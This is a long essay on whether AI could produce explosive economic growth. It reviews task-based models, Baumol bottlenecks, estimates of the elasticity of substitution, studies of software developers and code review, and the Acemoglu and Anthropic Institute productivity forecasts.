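An economy can behave like the AK case well before machines do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank very small tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute each needs. In their model, the tasks are complements, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time.

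Suppose the capital stock can do four times as much work as the labour force. While machines can do fewer than 80% of tasks, people are spread more thinly over the remaining tasks than machines are over theirs, so labour is scarce and well paid. Above 80%, there are more people than the remaining tasks can usefully employ. Some people must then take work that machines also do, for no more than it costs to use a machine, and this lowers everyone's wage to the same level. An extra machine now adds as much output as an extra person, and total output is proportional to the number of machines plus the number of people.

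But capital keeps accumulating, and once it can do nine times as much work as the labour force, the turning point is at 90% of tasks. Labour is then scarce again in an economy that has automated only 85%. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. With business as usual, the last tasks are never automated, and output and wages grow much as they did over the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five. Growth becomes about ten times faster, with the strongest effect in the five-year scenario, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover and rise with output once capital has caught up.

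The wage collapse does not contradict Restrepo's theorem, which compares wages with those in an economy without compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall from a level that machines had helped them reach, as the builders' wages do in the example. Korinek and Suh also find two ways the outcome could differ. Fixed resources such as minerals can eventually stop growth, with wages still collapsed. And a society that reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, can keep wages growing, but it loses more and more output by doing so.

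### What Moll and Imas accept, and what they doubt

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and a researcher at the same company advises planning for the economy to double within single years of the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) respond that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast. They hold this view even though they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They also agree that a textbook model with ordinary-looking parameters can produce a growth explosion, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck.

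One suggested check on a growth forecast is to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This check is a good way to catch careless forecasts, but it cannot show that a tenfold rise is impossible. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth in Asterisk, Besiroglu pointed out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Those countries could copy foreign technology, which a leading economy could not do, but their growth shows that roads, factories and power stations can multiply at that pace.

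Moll has bet money on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose 240,000 dollars if, at any time up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per head rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise they win 60,000 dollars from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the bet favours the optimists if the chance of explosive growth is above 20%. Moll and Ho would still win if the economy grew by 12% every year. In the "extreme" scenario for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), growth reaches 15% and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

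Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to make it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI speeds up technology by automating research.

The research assumption seems less strictly necessary than the others. The copying example reached 16% growth a year with no new technology, but only because extra copies could replace equipment. If they can't, double-digit growth needs much cheaper equipment or a far higher saving rate, and automated research is an obvious source of cheaper equipment. Cyber damage works like faster depreciation. Losing an extra 3% of capital every year lowers growth by three percentage points, which would cancel most of a 4–5% growth rate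 but only a tenth of a 30% rate.

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as commodities become cheap, people will spend more of their income on things whose value is inseparable from the person who provides them. By definition, compute cannot supply these, which would make Restrepo's first premise false. A technologist can point to the superhuman therapists in reply, or can argue that such work is supplementary and need not slow growth in the rest of the economy. The second reply works only if spending on such work stays limited, because if people spend most of their income on one another's company, most of GDP will grow no faster than the population.

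### The compute cost of physical work

How soon automation could reach the whole economy depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person, which is uncertain by several powers of ten. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about $10^{21}$ operations per second and a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. If replacing a worker took as much computation as a brain performs, today's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that language models need only $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ operations per second, so the same computers could run between 100 million and 10 billion copies.

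Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning, which is hard for people, takes machines comparatively little computation, while movement and perception, which are easy for people, take a great deal. Bara estimates that handling objects or moving around in real time takes $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second. In Bara's numerical example, world compute grows by 22% a year, and cognitive and physical work each earn half of income. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years but all the physical work only after 92, and in between labour keeps about half of income.

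Those 80 years come from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much compute, the widest gap that Bara's estimates allow. The narrowest gap is a hundredfold, which compute growing at 22% a year would close in 23 years. If compute doubled every year, it would close the wide gap in 23 years and the narrow one in about seven. Better software would shorten all of these times. But Bara's economy has only about half a million full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would add 35 years to the time needed to close either gap at 22% growth, or ten years if compute doubled annually.

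Restrepo already lets costs differ between tasks, although Bara presents the argument as relaxing an assumption that costs are uniform. A large cost gap therefore delays Restrepo's result but does not overturn it. The result would fail only if machines could never do some physical task or if compute had a ceiling. The builders in the table would then keep their half of income permanently, and output would grow half as fast as compute.

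Technologists have two main replies. One is that growth can surge before physical work is fully automated. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes Epoch AI's growth model, in which growth can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated. The other is that robots will do the physical work, including making more robots. Industry would then expand itself, as in the AK case, at a rate that depends on how long factories, mines and power stations take to produce their own equivalent. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, expects such robots to need more memory one day than any other use (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'*, 2026).

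A forecast from someone who sells robots is weak evidence about timing. The forecast also points to a cost, because robots and data centres would compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* warns that rising demand could push up the price of computing hardware, although better technology should push it down. It adds that the cost of robot bodies is unclear. According to *Old workers, young machines* (Rees, 2026), AI and robots currently replace people most readily in industries such as finance, and much less readily in agriculture and health care, which employ many more people.

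### Who would buy the output

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, have developed the objection about demand. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output invested, which would shrink the consumer market and reduce the returns to AI innovation. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a related model, in which capital owners and workers are separate households and firms weigh future returns before they innovate. Its scenarios differ in how far machines take over tasks and how heavily innovation relies on consumers.

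If output doubles while consumption's share of it falls from 80% to 40%, firms sell no more to consumers than before. But the share cannot keep halving for long, and once it stops falling, the consumer market grows as fast as output. The objection therefore explains a slow start to growth better than a permanent limit on it.

Imas works through a harsher version in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. On an island, 10 owners want 10 fish and 10 coconuts each. Their machines could produce 10,000 units, but the 100 former workers earn nothing, so the owners produce only 200. In a numerical version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, cheaper goods raise spending only a little, and output falls by nearly half. Imas doubts this would happen, because it would require labour's share to collapse, the rich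 to run out of things to want, and governments to do nothing. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also find that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, but that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, at some risk of higher inflation.

Imas's island also leaves out investment. The technologist replies that owners who have had enough fish can still create demand by ordering chips, robots and power stations. When Imas adds investment to the model, it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at its old level. He considers this unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more plentiful. In the AK case they would, because the return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates. If the return does fall, the owners stop ordering and demand falls short. Imas would guard against that with a sovereign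 wealth fund that gives everyone a stake in the capital, so that people who no longer earn wages can still buy what the machines make.

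## How tasks that are hard to automate limit growth

If machines can do most work but not all of it, spending shifts towards the work they cannot do, and that work comes to limit how fast the economy grows. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. When factories become more productive and raise pay, schools must also raise pay to keep their teachers, even though each teacher still teaches about as many children as before.

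Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the effect into a task-based model. Machines do a fraction $\beta$ of the tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks are complements. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the production function is

$$Y = \left[\frac{\beta^2}{K} + \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{L}\right]^{-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. Suppose the two are equal and machines do half the tasks, so that each side earns half of income. If the number of machines quadruples, output rises by 60%, but the machines' share of income falls to 20%, because their half of the work has become cheap and the economy needs only a little more of it. If machines then take over a third of the workers' tasks as well, output reaches 2.25 times its original level and the machines' share goes back to half. Unlimited machines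 confined to their original tasks could only have doubled output.

More machines therefore lower capital's share of income, and more automation raises it. Aghion and colleagues show that these effects can offset each other. If a constant fraction of the tasks people still do is automated each year, growth is steady, and in their example labour keeps earning about two thirds of income even as it does a shrinking share of tasks. This would explain why growth and labour's share changed little as automation advanced through most of the twentieth century.

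The steady growth rate in this model is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by $1-\sigma$. If σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth. Automating 5% a year would produce 10% growth, provided people saved enough to build the machines. Bottlenecks in this model therefore limit growth to a rate set by how quickly the remaining tasks are automated, which could be slow or fast.

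### When nine tenths of the tasks become free

Suppose people do all the work at first, spread evenly across tasks that matter equally, and σ is 0.5. AI then makes 90% of the tasks free and unlimited. Only people can do the other 10%, and the number of people doing them stays the same. Output behaves like the average speed of a journey in ten stages of equal length. If nine stages take no time and the tenth takes as long as before, the journey takes a tenth as long, so output rises tenfold.

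That assumes the workers stay in their old tasks, where they no longer add to output. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, so the last stage also takes a tenth of the time and output rises a hundredfold. For other values of σ, output is multiplied by $10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ if the workers stay and by $10^{1/(1-\sigma)}$ if they move.

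| σ | Workers stay | All workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1 billion times | 10 billion times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Moving the workers contributes a factor of ten to the gain at any σ below 1. The rest of the gain depends on σ and rises extremely steeply as σ approaches 1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and the gain at 0.67 is ten times the gain at 0.5. The billionfold gain at 0.9 is not a forecast, because it assumes that AI's part of the work is unlimited. In a real economy, energy or materials would run short long before the gain became that large.

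The gain happens once, and afterwards growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the last 10% of tasks. But a hundredfold rise spread over fifty years would still mean growth of 9.6% a year.

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula with shares of cost in place of shares of tasks. If some work accounts for a share $s$ of GDP and becomes free and unlimited, while nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

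$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%. They assume a share of one third for cognitive labour, so an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, but by only 19% if σ is 0.3. Jones's later journal article, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), uses a share of one half and also gets 19%, which matches the formula's result for a σ of 0.2. With σ at 0.5, a share of one half would double GDP.

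In these figures, the displaced workers stay idle. If cognitive workers are half the workforce and move into the remaining human jobs, and they do those jobs as well as the people already in them, GDP rises by 48% instead of 19%, with σ at 0.3 and a cost share of one third. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the first few years and the larger one to later decades.

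### Automation and American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used a task-based model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They reason that a firm gives a task to a machine at the moment when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the whole gain comes afterwards, from the machine's faster improvement. TFP growth is then

$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K m$$

where $m$ is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The term $b$ covers people getting better at their tasks, plus any growth that has nothing to do with machines or workers in particular.

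To separate $b$ from $m$, they needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. No official series records this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature. For each sector, the tool first listed the tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines in car manufacturing. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did an average of 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

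When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, and this alone makes labour look more effective. With σ at 0.3, the effect is 2.4% a year (1.7% divided by 0.7). Labour's measured effectiveness grew by only 2.3% a year, which leaves at most −0.1% for $b$. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These limits depend on the assumption that machines tend to take over tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this by Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines.

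Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements would have added very little to growth. With automation frozen in 1987, individual industries lose less, from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles, partly because the shorter period leaves less growth to lose.

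The 87% depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, one of which is σ. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, slides for a talk in January, the lost share ranges from 45% when σ is 0 to 284% when σ is 0.75. When σ is 0.5, then their preferred value, the share is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The same accounts imply that $b$ was at most −0.9% a year, which would mean that people, or the economy's general efficiency, got steadily worse for seventy years. I find that hard to believe, so I suspect that either σ is lower or ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation.

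The speed of automation is also uncertain. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their guaranteed advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their work, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The general finding, that growth came from using machines for more tasks and not just from better machines, also follows from the arithmetic of complements and seems safer than the percentage.

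### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project future growth. A fixed share of output pays for research, and the ideas it produces improve machines at every task, while people are assumed to improve by 0.5% a year. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. For the next 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people.

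In the second simulation, machines in the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means that the model no longer applies. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to a low rate. The simulated economy has already departed from the historical trend when the simulation begins in 2020, with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

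Whether growth settles down or explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ, which is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{p + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which people improve, $x$ is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_Y$ is the initial growth rate of total output, assumed to be 3%. The growth rate levels off if Φ is below 1 and keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 2 in the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 in the one based on private business. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, growth in the private-business simulation would eventually approach 19% a year, although extremely slowly.

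With σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula gives 1.3 for private business, and in the January version growth eventually exploded. The two versions still give similar numbers for the next few decades (19% of extra income by 2060 in January, 13% in March). In this model, growth therefore depends on the speed of automation in this century and on σ in the next. Jones summed up the results in May by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

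Even that may understate the pace of the faster case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a later version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor considers this too low and predicts at least 30% by then, expecting robots to match people at general-purpose labour by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring an old building and caring for a confused patient at night among the tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will be better at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The reply is logically valid, because σ measures how tightly an unautomated task limits output, not how long the task will stay unautomated. Someone who expects robots to improve quickly can therefore accept the economists' σ and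 still reject their forecast.

A related criticism is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines equally at all tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that firms would aim their research at bottlenecks, because removing one is enormously profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar response, with machines that get better at a task as they gather data from doing it. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks where data is scarce, so those tasks keep pace and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

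These models show that complementarity can speed up automation, but not that firms would succeed in automating the hard tasks. Hospitals and schools have been expensive for decades, so the reward for automating a nurse's or a teacher's work has long been large, yet people still do most of that work.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

Nobody observes σ between tasks directly. Economists instead estimate how easily capital replaces labour in a firm, an industry or a country. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such estimates that argues for an average of 0.3, and recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks, because some of the measured substitution is firms giving machines new tasks.

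Their other evidence comes from computers. Income from information technology rose from about 3.7% of value added in American private business to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over the same period, computing power grew enormously and computers spread into far more kinds of work, which should have raised computing's share of income. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, businesses would have bought enough extra computing as its price fell to raise that share.

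Critics object that such numbers come from organisations built around people. A firm where a manager signs every document will get little from faster drafting, so σ measured there would be low. A redesigned firm might not need signatures for most documents. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues more generally that parameters estimated from the past forty years may no longer hold after the last three to five years of AI progress.

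The data already reflect some redesign of organisations. Firms had plenty of time to reorganise around computers between 2000 and 2025, and many did, but computers' share of income still fell. The critics' best answer is that people kept doing the work that required judgement throughout this period. I think the evidence makes a σ below 1 very likely for today's mix of tasks, but we can infer little from it about how many of those tasks a redesigned organisation would keep.

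### Software as a test case

In software, AI already does much of the work of writing code, so the effect of the other stages of production should be visible there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their output.

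With all the tools that existed by early 2026, including agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. The gain shrinks at every later stage:

| Measure | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
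| Releases | 1.3 times |

This pattern gives an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. At that value, if writing code were half the cost of a release, even unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%.

The number of releases may be a poor measure of output, though, because a version with three times as many improvements still counts as one release. If releases have become bigger, the true σ is higher than 0.25. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can judge quality only indirectly and that their data leave out software that companies write for internal use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although trends before adoption were similar in both groups.

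One software firm pushed against the bottleneck by setting a target for output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that the number of merged pull requests per engineer should double within a year, and the firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at the firm, found that output per engineer hardly moved at first and came close to double only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% with experience.

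The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

Both camps can cite this case. An estimate of σ at the firm in 2024 would have been low, because extra code was worth little without extra reviewers. Within two years the firm had largely stopped needing those extra reviewers, as critics of low estimates expect when work is redesigned. But He and colleagues count pull requests, which are an intermediate product, and Demirer and colleagues find that pull requests rise much faster than releases. The gain was largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. If the same holds across firms, redesign will spread partly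 through new companies replacing old ones, which takes longer than buying a tool.

### Checking the work

In both studies, the need for someone to check that the work is right holds software back more than the work itself does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this point to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification, "not intelligence", becomes the binding constraint on growth.

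A translator who used to spend five hours on a document and now spends one hour checking a machine's version can deliver five times as many documents. Making the machine a thousand times faster would not increase output further. Output would rise again only if the translator checked faster or checked less.

Some firms have already chosen to check AI output less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between developers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who think people must stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Catalini and colleagues warn that an economy which deploys unverified work drifts towards "counterfeit utility", output that looks useful but isn't. GDP could keep rising for a while because buyers pay before they find out that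 the output isn't useful.

AI can do some of the checking too, since checking is also cognitive labour. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing with no visible rise in errors. However, counting undone changes captures only the errors that somebody noticed, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. How far AI can relieve the bottleneck probably depends on what is being checked. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but even a perfect reviewer would need time to find out whether a bridge design will last fifty years or whether a reorganised school teaches better.

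Most products, once made, still need people who want them. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since the middle of 2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's store. But they found no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch, and a growing share of the new apps had almost no users. The data do not yet show whether the extra apps are poor or people have no more time than before to discover good ones.

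## Growth forecasts from task-level savings, and the data so far

The long-run gains in task-based models depend heavily on σ. When savings are small, however, σ hardly matters, and a forecast needs little more than multiplication. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for about 1% less, so TFP rises by about 1%. This is Hulten's theorem, published in 1978:

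$$\Delta \ln TFP \approx \sum_i \omega_i a_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is task $i$'s share of total spending and $a_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. Firms will also use somewhat more of the cheaper task, but this adds almost nothing to the savings, because they had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks and small changes to that mix make little difference to total cost. Korinek and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any technology with constant returns to scale, provided the economy is efficient.

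In the example, the exact gain is 1.03% if σ is 0.5 and 1.11% if σ is 2. If AI makes the task 90% cheaper instead, the exact gain is 15% if σ is 0.5 and 90% if σ is 2, while multiplication gives 9%. The theorem is therefore a good guide to the effect of a technology that reduces costs slightly, but a poor one if the technology almost eliminates them.

### Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's

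In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used this method to forecast ten years of gains from AI, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

Acemoglu started with the tasks that AI could affect, which make up 20% of GDP. He assumed that automating 23% of them would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. AI would save 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work, so the saving is about 14% of total cost. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

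Aghion and Bunel's inputs give an estimated gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows how Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66% grows as their inputs replace his, one row at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that which is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
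| Average saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The first two inputs account for a factor of 6.5 out of a total of about 10. Acemoglu and his critics therefore disagreed mainly about how much work AI would do, and much less about how much it would save on each task.

### The same inputs in 2026

Both forecasts are more than two years old and are based on what AI seemed capable of then. Korinek and colleagues collected newer data for their own model, but their definitions differ slightly from Acemoglu's, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

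For the first input, Korinek and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work. By late 2025, people were using it on tasks that take up about 14% of working time, giving half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. This actual use is already close to the 20% that Acemoglu thought AI could affect at all. For 2030, they treat 20% as the low end of what AI could feasibly do and 50% as near the high end.

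Adoption within those tasks is lower than either 2024 forecast assumed for the decade. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI handles about 10% of the individual jobs (one contract review, say) within the tasks it affects. Evidence from field trials and leading firms suggests that AI makes each job 26% to 36% cheaper, which is close to the range between Acemoglu's figure and Aghion and Bunel's. Conversations with Claude imply a saving of about 80%, but Korinek and colleagues do not rely on it.

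Multiplying these readings by a labour share of 60% implies that AI had raised American TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% by the middle of 2026. That is roughly 40% to 60% of the rise Acemoglu forecast for a decade, in about a quarter of the time. The adoption figure of 10% is a judgement, and the estimate is proportional to it. Even so, the forecast of 0.07 points a year now looks too low unless adoption stalls.

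Acemoglu was also among more than 200 people who signed an open letter in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The letter urged policymakers to study AI's economic effects and build guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

### What the multiplication leaves out

Hulten's theorem weights each saving by current spending. A new treatment for a currently untreatable disease accounts for no current spending, so the formula assigns it no value, however much people would pay for it. The same is true of any new task that AI creates for people or for itself.

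The formula also estimates only TFP. More efficient production makes investment more profitable, and the extra machines raise output further. In the middle scenario of three from Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. But even with the added capital, small inputs to the formula lead to a small GDP forecast. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is slightly below 1.6%.

Finally, the formula treats each saving as a one-time increase in the level of productivity. But if AI speeds up research, it can raise the growth rate for a long time.

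### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues try to fill some of these gaps with a model they built for the Anthropic Institute. It divides jobs into cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive occupations, where it either assists workers or automates their tasks. The model sets σ at 0.5. Workers who lose cognitive jobs must look for work elsewhere, which takes time and causes unemployment.

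All three scenarios start from the same figures for how much work AI affects and how widely firms use it. They differ in how quickly AI spreads and improves, and in how much a given amount of AI disrupts workers.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those jobs done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
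| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on each job | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results at the start of 2030* | | | |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
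| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of all work, close to the 4.6% in Acemoglu's earlier forecast. In the extreme scenario, it does 30%, exactly the share that Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs imply, but it reaches that share within four years and saves more on each job.

The pace of AI matters more for GDP than its disruptiveness. If displaced workers could change jobs instantly, the model's equations would give a GDP gain of about 43% with all the extreme assumptions. The gain would be about 24% with the extreme pace but the modest scenario's mix of automation and new tasks, and only about 3.5% with the modest pace and the extreme mix. Automation raises GDP more than assistance does because firms can add capital, while the number of workers is fixed.

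The growth rates are for the final year, not averages over the whole period. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026, an average of about 10% a year. (Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% is a little below the final year of the substantial scenario.) The model doesn't imply that growth of 15% would last. That rate comes from AI's share of all work rising from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, and the share cannot exceed 62% because the model excludes robots.

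In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, yet the annual return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% because capital can be used for more kinds of work. A simple account of diminishing returns would not predict this rise. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Total pay is almost the same as without AI, because cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain.

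These results depend on how readily people supply capital when returns rise, which Korinek and colleagues had to assume. If capital responds only a third as strongly as in their main version, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%.

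Faster research contributes little to the forecast. In the model, research receives a set share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it. But a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

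Anthropic's own summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The model includes any effect of AI improving itself in the assumed saving on each job, rather than deriving that process. The 15.4% therefore shows what would follow if AI improved that rapidly, but it is not evidence that it will.

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects these scenarios describe, and it benefits if investors and governments take the higher ones seriously. Its cofounder Jack Clark leads the Institute, and the measure of AI use comes from Anthropic's own product. But Korinek and colleagues publish every equation and assumption and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their results also include 18% unemployment among cognitive workers, which is unlikely to help Anthropic's marketing.

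They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI will be, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. Feeding each person's answers into the model gives a median growth rate of 5.3%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Individual views vary widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time.

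### Coyle's objection

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks such models address the wrong question. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she writes that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how much more people could produce, and few are about what the extra production would be for. In her view, growth comes from problems that people still want solved, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply.

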